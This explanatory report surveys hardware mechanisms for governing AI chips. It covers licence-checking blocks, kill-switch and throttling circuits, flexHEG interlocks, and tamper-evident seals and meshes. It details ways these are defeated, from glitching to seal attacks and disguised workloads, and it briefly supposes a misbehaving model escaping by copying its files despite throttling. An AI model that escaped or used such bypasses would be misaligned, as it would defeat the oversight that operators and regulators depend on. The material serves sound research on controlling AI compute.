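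The blocks would take up little space. Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, for which Petrie uses a published design of about 9,000 gates. A gate is a basic logic circuit of roughly four transistors, so this comes to 36,000 transistors, or about 40,000 for the whole block. On an H100, 10,000 blocks would need

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

which is 0.5% of the chip's 80 billion. This counts transistors but not the wiring between them, and Petrie expects that scattering so many blocks could complicate the chip's layout.

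An old licence would work again only if a block generated a nonce for which the authoriser had already signed a licence. Petrie assumes 36 trillion past licences. That figure fits a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, receiving two licences a day for five years. (The paper's footnote gives 1,000 blocks per chip, which would make 3.6 trillion.) The chance that a new nonce matches any of them is

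36 × 10¹² / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁵.

Even if all ten billion blocks generated a new nonce every second for five years, the chance of a single match would be about one in six million.

This holds only if the nonces are truly random. If a fault or an attacker left just 20 of the 128 bits unpredictable, a block would have about a million possible nonces, and the 3,650 licences it had received over five years would cover one in every 287 of them. Petrie therefore recommends combining several sources of randomness in each block.

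Issuing 36 trillion licences in five years means signing about 230,000 a second, so computers would have to do it. People could still decide which owners should get licences.

The nonces also have to leave the data centre, which could worry owners who keep their machines off the internet. For each licence, a chip would send out 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each, or 160 kilobytes, though Petrie puts the figure at about 10 kilobytes. With two licences a day, a site with 100,000 chips would send out 32 gigabytes of random-looking numbers daily. If someone had secretly designed the blocks to disguise stolen data as nonces, they could send out the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 in about 25 days.

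### Getting past the blocks

Petrie's main goal is to stop a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. The attacker has to get past thousands of blocks without damaging the logic beside them, whereas someone attacking a computer system usually needs to find only one way in. Suppose an attack on one block works 99.9% of the time and the attacker has to defeat 10,000 blocks. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. At 99.99% per block, it rises to 37%.

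Circuit editing comes closest to this independent case. Laboratories can cut and redraw wires inside a chip with a focused ion beam. According to Petrie, the most common of these machines are too imprecise for the newest chips, and if the security transistors were placed beside the logic they control, a slip would ruin the chip. Even at one edit an hour around the clock, 10,000 edits to one chip would take almost 14 months. Ansari sees a weakness in the same layout because the blocks lie exposed across the chip, with no single sealed boundary around them. A casing around the chip could provide that boundary.

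The calculation is less reassuring for glitching, in which an attacker briefly disturbs a circuit to cause an error during a security check. A laser disturbs one spot, but a change in supply voltage can affect many blocks at once. Petrie proposes that blocks run their checks at random times, so that one disturbance cannot disrupt them all, and that detectors reset the allowance when they sense a glitch. A false alarm caused by ordinary electrical noise would then stop a licensed chip.

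If part of the chip has no block controlling it, an attacker could avoid the blocks without touching them by rewriting the work to run only there. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to make sure that several blocks gate every path. The auditors would also have to consider whether software can route work around the parts of a chip that have stopped, because an attacker might settle for whatever still runs.

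Redundancy also exposes honest owners to more accidental faults. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking during the chip's life, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have a 1% chance of losing at least one. Petrie expects chipmakers to control such faults with the methods they already use for other circuits.

### Stolen and destroyed signing keys

A thief with the authoriser's private key could license every chip that accepts it, without opening any of them. The firmware scheme can recover from this because the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so an update can replace it. But the scheme also depends on the chipmaker's signing key. Anyone with that key could approve firmware that has no licence check, and Petrie points out that an employee could do the same from inside the company.

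In the embedded design, the public key is part of the circuit, so no update can remove it, and a stolen private key would work for as long as the chips lasted. Petrie suggests limiting the damage by giving each batch of chips a different key. The factory would have to change the pattern it prints on the chips for each new key, so the batches would probably be large.

If someone destroyed the private key instead, every chip would use up its allowance and stop for good. Backups protect against this, but each one is another copy that someone could steal. Petrie also suggests splitting the authority to sign, so that several parties have to cooperate. To compare the options, suppose each storage site has a 1% chance of theft and a 1% chance of destruction, and that all these events are independent.

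| Arrangement | Chance that thieves can sign | Chance that nobody can sign |
|---|---|---|
| One key at one site | 1% | 1% |
| Full copies at five sites | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Five holders, any three can sign | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |

The quorum performs well on both criteria. Its advantage shrinks if all five holders buy the same key-storage equipment, since one flaw could then expose every site. Choosing the holders is both a political and a technical problem.

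### Algorithms fixed in silicon

An attacker who can calculate a private key from the public one does not need to steal it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased AI models. The statement does not name the affected algorithms. It says the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and that they pose no immediate threat to the public. They do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, a move they had expected to take several years.

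Petrie's main design checks signatures with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve algorithm that is common on the internet but is not one of the post-quantum standards. ECDSA could therefore be among the affected algorithms, though the statement does not confirm this.

Chip designers can't wait to see what happens, because an algorithm chosen at the start of development would have to stay secure for seven to nine years. Petrie's 2024 paper gives an estimate of two to four years for a hardware version of offline licensing, and the later paper assumes five years of use. Three days before the announcement about the weaknesses, Amazon, Apple, Google and five other companies backed the US government's call for a faster switch, according to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Those companies can change much of their software with an update, but the owner of a chip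 with 10,000 ECDSA circuits cannot change any of them. Having many blocks would not help either, because anyone able to forge one licence could forge them all.

A firmware scheme is easier to update, but the small program that checks the firmware is permanent and also relies on a signature algorithm. If attackers break that algorithm, they can install firmware with no licence check.

Newer algorithms also carry risks, because researchers have had less time to attack them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It also reports a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

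Petrie recommends putting several kinds of block on each chip, some of them quantum-resistant, so that if one algorithm is broken, blocks using the others still work. The estimate of 0.5% of the chip is for the elliptic-curve blocks alone. If a quantum-resistant block were ten times as large, adding 1,000 of them would take up another 0.5% of the chip.

### Blocks that rely on less

Petrie also sketches three kinds of block, each without something the main design needs. The first has no random number generator. Its nonce combines the block's identity number with a count of the licences it has used, so no nonce repeats. The block keeps the count in antifuses, tiny links that it can close once and never reopen. One licence a day for five years would need 1,825 antifuses, which Petrie rounds up to 2,000. Two a day would need 3,650, and every restart would use one more antifuse because the allowance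 returns to zero when the power goes off. Closing an antifuse requires a high voltage from a source that several blocks would probably share. An attacker who disabled this source might freeze the count and reuse an old licence.

The second uses a secret 256-bit key, shared by the block and the authoriser, instead of public keys. The authoriser uses the key with AES to produce a licence that only a holder of the key could have made. This avoids the mathematics behind public-key signatures, but it puts a secret on the chip that an attacker could try to extract. Petrie would give every block a different key, so that extracting one would not unlock the rest. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, the authoriser would have to keep 320 gigabytes of keys, and anyone who copied them could license every chip.

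The third uses no cryptography. The factory writes 10,000 random bits into the block and gives the authoriser a copy. The nonce picks out 50 positions, and a valid licence contains the 50 bits stored there. No advance in mathematics can help an attacker work out random bits they have never seen. But each licence reveals up to 50 bits to anyone who records it. To slow this disclosure, Petrie would issue these licences monthly and allows for about 100 over five years. At worst, they would reveal 5,000 bits, half the secret.

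Petrie estimates that an attacker who knew half of the 50 requested bits would still need about a year to forge a licence. The other 25 bits have 2²⁵, or 33.6 million, possible combinations, and trying them all would take 388 days if the block forced a one-second delay per attempt.

That estimate is too high, because the number of unknown bits changes from one nonce to the next. An attacker who gets a new nonce after each failure will sometimes receive one with far fewer than 25 unknown bits, and most successful guesses will come from these lucky draws. For any one position, the attacker knows the bit half the time and guesses correctly in half of the remaining cases, so the chance of a right answer is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. For all 50 positions it is

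0.75⁵⁰ ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻⁷,

or about 1 in 1.8 million. At one attempt a second, the average wait is 20 days.

But 100 licences reveal half the secret only in the worst case. If the nonces choose positions at random, some positions repeat, and 100 licences reveal about 39% of the bits. Sixty licences, one a month for the five years, reveal 26%. The result is very sensitive to the share of bits revealed.

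| Share of the secret revealed | Chance per attempt | Average time at one attempt a second |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (100 licences with no overlap) | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 20 days |
| 39% (100 licences at random) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | About 2 years |
| 26% (60 licences at random) | 9.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | About 350 years |

These times are for one block. If a chip had 10,000 such blocks and the attacker worked on all of them at once, breaking the last one would take about 200 days on average in the worst case, and the attacker would gain a month's use. A designer could also make the attack impractical at little extra cost by using 20,000 secret bits, with 100 in each licence. Half of the secret would still leak in the worst case, but the average time to forge a licence for one block would rise from 20 days to about 100,000 years.

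### Stopping or slowing a chip by command

An expiring licence is poorly suited to emergencies, because a chip with days of allowance left will keep running. If an AI system misbehaves in its operator's own data centre, the operator knows where the chips are and can send them a command. In *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, Forzani (2026) designed a circuit for this purpose. A trusted monitor outside the chip sends a 64-byte message. The circuit authenticates the message with a stored secret key, checks a counter to rule out a replay, and then disables or slows the chip. Software on the chip has no interface for turning the circuit off.

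Forzani wrote the design in a hardware description language and verified it on two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. This goes further than Petrie's paper design, but it is not yet a manufactured chip. The cryptographic part takes up less than one millionth of a GPU's area. On a chip the size of an H100, that is about 80,000 transistors, or two of Petrie's blocks. Authenticating a message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, roughly a microsecond at the A100's speed.

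The circuit is an energise-to-trip switch, so it does nothing if the message does not arrive. This makes it unsuitable for smuggled chips, because their new owners would block the message. It suits an operator who wants the switch to work, as long as the AI system cannot interfere with the monitor or the connection.

An operator who only suspects a problem may hesitate to stop a whole chip. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose slowing the chip by degrees instead. Their circuits restrict the flow of data between a GPU's memory and its arithmetic units, which then sit idle more often. Three of the circuits act on the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares. The fourth limits access to the smaller memories inside each processing core.

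Ma and colleagues simulated an A100 running typical language-model calculations in two phases, reading a prompt and writing the answer. The table shows the loss of performance at the strongest setting, which cuts a resource to one-eighth or makes a delay eight times as long. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

| What the circuit restricts | Loss while reading | Loss while writing | Flip-flops added |
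|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Delay in reaching the L2 cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Rate of replies from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Access to memory inside the cores | 63% | 17% | None |

No single circuit slows both phases well, so a chip would need at least two. With the three circuits that mainly affect the reading phase, performance settled at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. The paper converts 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's speed they take 57 microseconds.

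Six other programs, including scientific and graphics software, mostly lost much less performance than the language models did. The main exception was a physics simulation that also depends heavily on the memory inside the cores. An operator could therefore slow a suspicious model while leaving other customers' work on the same chip largely unaffected. Turning off whole cores, by contrast, slowed almost everything. The study's simulations did not include training runs.

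An 80% loss makes a task take five times as long, which gives people more time to investigate. It is a much weaker restriction than RAND's 1%, since 100,000 throttled chips would still do the work of 20,000. Ma and colleagues also assume that nobody can alter the hardware on the chip, and they leave detecting misbehaviour and authenticating commands to other systems. The throttles would also do little to prevent a model from escaping. They slow its calculations, but copying its files needs very little calculation, so the copy could probably still leave at the full speed of the network connection.

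## Control points on a chip's data path

A stolen copy of a model has to leave through a data connection, and the chips in a large training run have to exchange results through data connections too. A device on those connections could control what leaves each chip and who can read it, which a throttle can't do.

Such a device is central to flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The device, called a guarantee processor, is a small computer separate from the accelerator that checks the accelerator's work against agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects both from tampering. The rules are software, so authorised parties can change them after the chips are in use. Petrie's security blocks check only whether a chip has a licence, whereas a guarantee processor could also check what the chip is doing.

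### How the idea changed

The concept comes from the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes his original version, in which each chip would enforce internationally agreed rules on its own, using bug-free software inside a casing that nobody could break into. No authority would need to know who owned the chip or where it was.

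The *flex HEGs memo*, an outline from July 2024, includes an interlock that instructions must pass through before the main processor can load them. A month later, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) set out a full design.

By April 2025 the group, which includes Dalrymple, considered the original version infeasible, at least for early devices. A chip cannot detect its owner's intentions, and nobody could justifiably trust new hardware to be flawless. Inspectors would sometimes have to visit, so they would need a register of owners and locations. The 2025 design therefore makes enforcement optional. A device could instead produce signed evidence that its owner had kept the rules, for which a tamper-evident enclosure would be enough. To enforce an agreement against an owner who openly breaks it, the enclosure would have to disable the accelerator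 before anyone could bypass the guarantee processor.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the 2025 work. A private round of $4.1 million funded prototypes, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, contributed $2.7 million of it. The largest sums went to two companies, Earendil and Amodo Design. In its *Application Announcement* (2024), the fund had asked for prototypes within 12 months. Longview Philanthropy later offered another $2 million to $10 million for a wider range of devices, through its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*.

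Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect a working version for leading accelerators to cost $10 million to $100 million, which is a small sum for the task. Their estimates for the separate parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of integrating them.

The known prototypes are modest. In 2024 a team was building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf components for under $5,000 a unit, and Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use in detail. A team listed by PL Network reports that it has demonstrated policy-enforcing hardware at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere. As of the end of 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of an interlock on a data-centre accelerator, so the design's performance figures are still estimates.

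### Through the interlock, step by step

In the interlock version of flexHEG, all data and instructions enter and leave the accelerator through one component. It would work roughly like this:

1. Encrypted data arrives at the enclosure. The interlock decrypts it, confirms which device sent it and holds it in a buffer, a small temporary memory.
2. The guarantee processor reads some or all of the buffer and compares it with the current rules.
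3. If the rules permit the work, the interlock passes the data on. If not, the accelerator receives nothing to work on.
4. The accelerator does its calculations and returns the results to the interlock.
5. The guarantee processor logs the exchange. The interlock then blocks the results or encrypts them so that only approved devices can read them.
6. If the owner needs to prove something about the work, the guarantee processor signs a short statement, for example that training a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The statement leaves out everything else.

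The accelerator can remain a black box, so its maker doesn't have to reveal the design and other parties don't have to trust it. However, nobody outside the chip sees step 4, so a rigged accelerator could return false readings of how much work it did. The guarantee processor's own clock gives a more reliable upper bound on that work. An H100 can do at most 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, or 1.7 × 10²⁰ a day, so 10,000 of them would need at least 58 days to do 10²⁶, regardless of the readings they return. This bound is crude, because a chip running at half speed would appear to have done twice its actual work.

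The guarantee processor could also repeat some of the calculations. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell, Nvidia's successor to the H100. If it rechecked one block of results in 192, chosen at random, a developer who falsified 100 blocks would have a 59% chance of escaping detection. With 900 falsified blocks, the chance would be below 1%.

### Keys for a cluster

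Viewed alone, an accelerator in a large training run appears to be doing ordinary matrix arithmetic, so the guarantee processors can recognise the run only by identifying which chips are working together. Petrie and Aarne propose encrypting all traffic between the chips, so that no chip can use another's data until its own guarantee processor has the right key.

The operator first declares a map of the cluster that shows which devices will send data to which. Each guarantee processor finds its own recipients on the map and gets their public keys. It can look them up in a table stored on the device or request them from an outside governance body, which might refuse or set limits on time and bandwidth. The processor then generates a random session key, loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data, and sends each recipient a copy encrypted with that recipient's public key. Each recipient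 decrypts its copy with its private key, checks the sender's approval if the rules require it, and loads the session key into the circuit that decrypts incoming data. From then on the devices use a fast shared-key cipher.

If an outside body issues the keys, it learns the layout of every cluster before work starts. It could also cap a cluster at 1,000 accelerators by refusing to approve more.

Each sender uses the same session key for all its recipients, because training often involves sending the same data to many chips. In a cluster where 1,000 accelerators all exchange data, this takes 1,000 session keys instead of 499,500, one for each pair. But an attacker who breaks into one device gets the session keys of every device that sends to it, and could then read those devices' messages or forge new ones. Senders could expose forgeries by occasionally signing a summary of their traffic with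 their private keys, but this would not stop the eavesdropping.

An attacker who broke the public-key algorithm could decrypt session keys sent between devices without opening any enclosure. In the recorded talk *flexHEG*, Davidad recommends building in fast post-quantum circuits because owners may need them before the hardware wears out. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make this advice more urgent.

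### Adding up the work

Once the links are secure, the interlocks can count the operations used to produce a model. Each interlock keeps a log with a separate entry for every accelerator that contributed to its data, and it attaches the log to whatever it sends. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own log. Where both logs have an entry for the same accelerator, it keeps the higher count.

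Logging each chip's operations separately prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000.

For a million accelerators, the log would be about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant beside the gigabytes that accelerators usually exchange. But it could be a problem for programs that send thousands of small messages, because a network card that carries 100 gigabytes a second would need 0.3 milliseconds to send the log with each message.

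A developer might also try to reset the count by presenting the results of one run as fresh training data for the next. To prevent this, the interlock could demand proof that outside data already existed some months earlier, such as an entry in a public blockchain. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10²⁷. The nine waits between them would take 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten restarts and get 30.)

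### Changing the rules

A guarantee processor accepts an update to its rules only if at least *k* of *n* authorised signers have signed it. The processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the update, and checks each signature against that hash and the list of authorised signers. It ignores repeat signatures and those from anyone not on the list. Adjusting a number within a preset range might need a simple majority, while replacing the whole system might need a larger one.

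An update can also change the list of signers or the threshold, so an agreement between two countries could add members without new hardware. But if five of seven signers could approve any change, those five could remove the other two. Requiring unanimity for changes to the list would prevent this but would give every member a veto.

Owners could also decline to install an update. This does no harm if the device only reports compliance, because its signed statements identify the rules it checked. A device that enforces new rules would need licences that expire and specify the oldest acceptable version. Three-month licences would let an owner ignore a new rule for up to three months. Davidad wants the rules to be updatable perhaps every 10 minutes, so that authorities can respond to an AI emergency. Isolated sites could receive updates through a data diode, which lets data in but not out.

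To limit the signers' power, a device could have a permanent set of minimum rights, such as running at reduced speed whatever the signers decide. Petrie and Aarne point out that nobody could repair a security flaw in this fallback without the owners' cooperation.

### What the encryption costs

The interlock has to encrypt data as fast as the data moves. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for an H100 that uses AES-GCM, a method that hides data and also reveals any alteration. AES with a 256-bit key puts data through 14 rounds of about four operations each, or roughly 50 operations per byte. The check for alterations adds half as much again, which makes 75. As a share of the H100's 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the cost is

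share = (bytes per second × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵).

| Connection | Traffic per second | Share of the H100's operations |
|---|---|---|
| Memory beside the chip | 3,000 gigabytes | 11% |
| NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between accelerators | 900 gigabytes | 3% |
| PCIe, the standard link to other components | 128 gigabytes | 0.5% |

Petrie and Aarne's printed formula for PCIe repeats the memory speed of 3,000 gigabytes per second, which would give 11% again. Their stated result of 0.5% comes from using the PCIe speed of 128 gigabytes per second, which they give elsewhere.

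These are order-of-magnitude estimates. The H100 reaches 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second only when it multiplies matrices, and AES is a different kind of calculation. Separate circuits would do the encryption, so the percentages are a rough guide to the energy and space needed, and circuits built for the purpose would probably need less. They could also add very little delay, because they can prepare most of the encryption before the data arrives. The H100 can already encrypt its PCIe traffic, although its method slows the traffic down.

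### Four places to put the guarantee processor

An interlock close to the accelerator's core can monitor more but must handle more traffic. The table compares the main positions that Petrie and Aarne consider.

| Position | Access to data | Security | Speed of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator's die | The chip's internal state and its memory | Strongest, because the signals stay inside the chip, but hard for outsiders to audit | Slow for new circuits, faster for new firmware on existing ones |
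| In the memory | The model and intermediate results | Strong, because the memory is essential and hard to manufacture | Slow, because memory with built-in processors is still in development |
| In the network card | Traffic between servers, and possibly memory | Weaker, because an owner could detach the card more easily | Faster, because other firms can make the cards |
| On an add-on board | Power use, and possibly memory | Weakest, because the board is off the data path and its readings are easier to fake | Probably fastest, because the board plugs in |

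Nvidia's GPUs reportedly already contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, so the company could try the first position with a firmware update. Chips with new circuits would take far longer, 3.7 to 7.9 years, to replace older ones in frontier work.

Petrie and Aarne favour the network card for outside developers. Amazon already uses its own cards as a security boundary between customers and installs them in Nvidia's NVL72 racks. A new card would still need the cooperation of the large cloud companies, which have their own networking and encryption hardware.

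An interlock in the network card would also leave a gap, because the 72 accelerators in an NVL72 rack exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the cards. The interlock could not monitor each accelerator separately, but an enclosure around the whole rack would let inspectors treat the rack as one device. This might be good enough, because 72 accelerators are few compared with the 16,000 H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3.1. The racks also have a second network for storage and the internet. A stolen model would probably leave through that network, so its cards would need interlocks too.

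### Breakdowns, bypasses and faster links

An accelerator with only one route for data stops when that route fails. Meta's training run, which used 16,000 accelerators without interlocks, had 466 interruptions in 54 days. If each accelerator had had an interlock that failed once a century on average, the run would have had about 24 more interruptions.

The interlock is also a single point of failure, since a flaw in its firmware could expose every device of the same design. An attacker might also avoid it by obtaining accelerators that don't yet have guarantee processors. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues suggested in 2024 that makers could cryptographically pair each accelerator with one guarantee processor and design the accelerator not to run without it. Pairing would not stop someone from using chips made without the mechanism. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled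 Guarantees* (2025) lists stockpiles of such chips, and secret factories making more, among the ways around the system.

The encryption circuits have to keep pace with each new generation of faster links. Petrie and Aarne want a card that can encrypt 800 or 1,600 gigabits a second, or has a clear path to those speeds. If the circuits fall behind, the interlock could check a random sample of the traffic for alterations and leave the rest unprotected. If it checked one block in 1,000, an attacker who altered 100 blocks would escape detection 90% of the time, while one who altered 5,000 would escape less than 1% of the time. This fallback would not keep the traffic secret, so it would not stop anyone from copying a model in transit.

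Detailed records also become unwieldy as clusters grow. Describing each task would generate about 10 kilobytes of data a second per accelerator, or 10 gigabytes a second for a million of them. No single device could store all of that for long, so the guarantee processors would have to divide up the analysis.

### Disguised work and imprecise rules

An interlock can show that data moved between two chips, but not what the data was for. Petrie and Aarne suggest that software could classify each job from its power use, memory use and communication patterns. A developer who didn't mind getting caught could keep altering a forbidden job until the classifier accepted it, though the alterations would probably make the job less efficient, which is some deterrent. Cheating in secret would be harder, because inspectors could later run an improved classifier on the old logs.

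Alternatively, developers could declare every operation, and the guarantee processor could check the declarations against what the accelerator did. Petrie and Aarne consider this the most valuable goal for research, but it is far from ready. Even a complete and accurate record would not reveal every evasion. A developer could train several specialised networks separately, each below the legal limit, then combine them into a system that sends each question to the most suitable one. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model built with the same resources, so they would set the limits lower to allow for this.

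The hardest rules to enforce are about purpose. An AI system that searches a program for security flaws does the same calculations whether its owner plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. A rule that models must be safe is similarly difficult to enforce, because nobody can yet define "safe" precisely enough for a guarantee processor to test a model whose developer is trying to make it pass. Limits on the number of operations, the size of a cluster or the destinations of a model's files are much more promising, since the interlock can measure all three.

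Imprecise definitions could also leave the owners unprotected. Dalrymple's original version would have permanently barred future updates from adding backdoors or making chips report to an authority. To enforce that ban, the device would need a formal definition of a backdoor, which Petrie and colleagues think is probably infeasible for early versions.

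## How an enclosure senses tampering

A guarantee processor is useful only if the owner can't open the casing and run the accelerator without the processor. An inspector can check a tamper-evident casing later, but a tamper-responsive casing has to keep measuring something an intruder would disturb, such as the resistance of a wire or the path of radio waves through a server.

### Seals and cameras at nuclear sites

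The IAEA verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities in 2023. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* describes the seal that inspectors have used since the 1960s, a copper and brass capsule no larger than a coin. An inspector passes a wire around the container and through the capsule, then snaps the capsule shut. Perhaps years later, an inspector checks the wire and the container for damage, cuts the wire and takes the seal to Vienna, where staff examine the unique markings inside it. To avoid detection, an intruder would have to repair the wire invisibly or replace the seal with a copy that has the same hidden markings.

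Inspectors can check a newer seal, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, on the spot. They take three photographs when they attach it and compare them with new ones on the next visit. The COBRA seal, which the IAEA also uses, has a bundle of optical fibres instead of a wire. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, so a replacement would almost certainly have a different pattern of cut fibres.

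A seal can show that someone opened a container, but not who did it or when. Cameras can record both, provided nobody can substitute old images for live ones. The IAEA's next-generation cameras sit in tamper-indicating containers, run on long-lasting batteries and protect their images with three layers of cryptography. In a data centre, a camera could record someone taking a server out of a rack, but not what they did to it in another room.

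### Johnston's attacks on 244 seals

Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent 15 years studying how to defeat seals. They counted a seal as defeated only if they could open it and then restore it, or replace it with a counterfeit, without the usual inspection revealing the attack. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that one person with low-tech tools could defeat all 244 designs studied, from cheap mechanical seals to expensive electronic ones.

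| Fastest attack on each seal | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry it out | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Cost of repeating it on another seal | 9 cents | 62 cents |
| Time to devise it | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |

At 43 seconds each, one person could defeat the seals on 1,000 racks in 12 hours. More expensive seals were hardly better, since each extra dollar added an average of 0.3 seconds to the attack.

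The times are for someone who has practised, and learning an attack often took much longer than devising it. Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* reports an earlier study of 94 seals, in which their 132 attacks took between 3 seconds and 125 minutes. Some attacks required considerable practice or the manual skill of an average artist or craftsman, but many did not.

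The evidence that inspectors would miss the attacks is weaker than the main result suggests. Of the 393 attacks in the 2006 study, the team proved only 7% in blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals. Another 7% passed less formal tests. For 52%, the users agreed after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work, and for the remaining 34% the team relied on its own judgement. Even if only the tested attacks worked, a buyer could not easily tell which seals were safe, because price is a poor guide.

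Johnston's main advice is to train inspectors in the weaknesses of the particular seal they are checking. They should practise on samples of attacked seals and look for the most likely attacks. About 60% of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures, which more often changed how people install or inspect the seal than the seal itself. But *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) found that users almost never adopted such changes.

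Johnston also sees a basic flaw in ordinary seals. They have to preserve the evidence of tampering until the inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide it. His team built nearly two dozen prototypes of an "anti-evidence" seal. The installer stores a piece of information in the seal, which erases it as soon as it detects tampering. The intruder then has no evidence to hide and can't restore the information. A casing that erases a cryptographic key uses the same principle, because the device can no longer sign messages with that key afterwards.

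### From lid switches to meshes

Banks needed such casings to protect customers' PINs from bank staff. According to *Tamper Resistance*, the power supply to the key memory in early bank modules ran through lid switches, so opening the lid erased the keys. An attacker could cut through the side instead. Manufacturers added light and tilt sensors, but a maintenance engineer could disable these on one visit and take the keys on the next. Manufacturers then encased the core in hard epoxy, which a patient attacker could scrape away. Guards were supposed to watch the engineer but rarely understood the work. A data centre operator has even better access to the hardware than that engineer had.

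IBM's answer was to surround the electronics with a conductor that an intruder would break. A circuit passes a small current through the conductor and measures its resistance,

R = ρL/A,

where ρ depends on the material, L is the conductor's length and A is its cross-section. If a drill cuts the conductor, the current stops. If a tool connects two parts of it, the current takes a short cut, so L and the resistance fall.

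In the mid-1980s, IBM's µABYSS system used loops of thin wire wound loosely through epoxy. Slow sandblasting could expose the wire without breaking it, and an attacker could then bridge the part they wanted to cut. In 2018 the security researcher Sergei Skorobogatov showed that wires in epoxy were still vulnerable by exposing a working, battery-powered chip beneath them in a commercial security device.

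The IBM 4753, launched in 1991, had a membrane printed with conductive ink. In its successor, the 4758, four overlapping zigzag conductors ran through a plastic sheet. IBM embedded the sheet in a chemically similar material, so someone cutting into the casing would have trouble finding the conductors, let alone connecting to them.

Immler, Obermaier and colleagues describe two later designs in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*. The mesh of the IBM 4765 has four layers of conductors without visible gaps, and the conductors on the most sensitive layer are no more than 0.3 mm apart. The layout varies between devices, so an attacker who has practised on one still has to find the conductors in the next. Hewlett-Packard's Atalla module is much simpler. Its two covers are clamped together, and prying them apart breaks several electrical contacts. Its mesh has 1 mm tracks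 that form a single loop.

An attacker might defeat a resistance sensor by replacing part of the mesh with a resistor of the same value. It is harder to do this with capacitance, which is the amount of charge that two separated conductors store for each volt between them. For two flat conductors of overlapping area A at a distance d,

C = εA/d,

where ε depends on the material between them. A hole reduces the overlap and changes the material. A metal tool nearby can also change the reading without touching either conductor. The capacitances in such a mesh can be so small that a bypass wire would disturb the measurement it was meant to preserve.

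Chipmakers also put meshes on the chips themselves. STMicroelectronics introduced one for smartcards in 1995, with a sensing line that zigzagged across the top of the chip. Laboratories can now rent a focused ion beam, the machine that cuts and redraws wires, for about $100 an hour. Anderson considers it straightforward to get through such a shield while it has no power. A mesh therefore needs constant power, usually from a battery, or some way to reveal damage done while it was off.

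### Cold, radiation, light and voltage

Some attacks leave the mesh intact, and the best known is cooling. Most modules keep their keys in memory that loses its contents without power, but some of this memory can hold data for several seconds below about −20°C, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. A thief who froze a module might therefore be able to read the keys after the alarm had cut the power. Better modules have a temperature sensor that triggers erasure before the memory gets that cold.

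Radiation can imprint data on memory so that it survives erasure, so some modules also have a radiation sensor. Storing the same data for a long time has a similar effect. Anderson describes a module that had stored the same master keys for years. When it started up, about 90% of the relevant bits took their old values, which was enough to recover the keys. An alarm does not protect against this gradual imprinting, so designers have to avoid leaving a key in the same memory location for too long.

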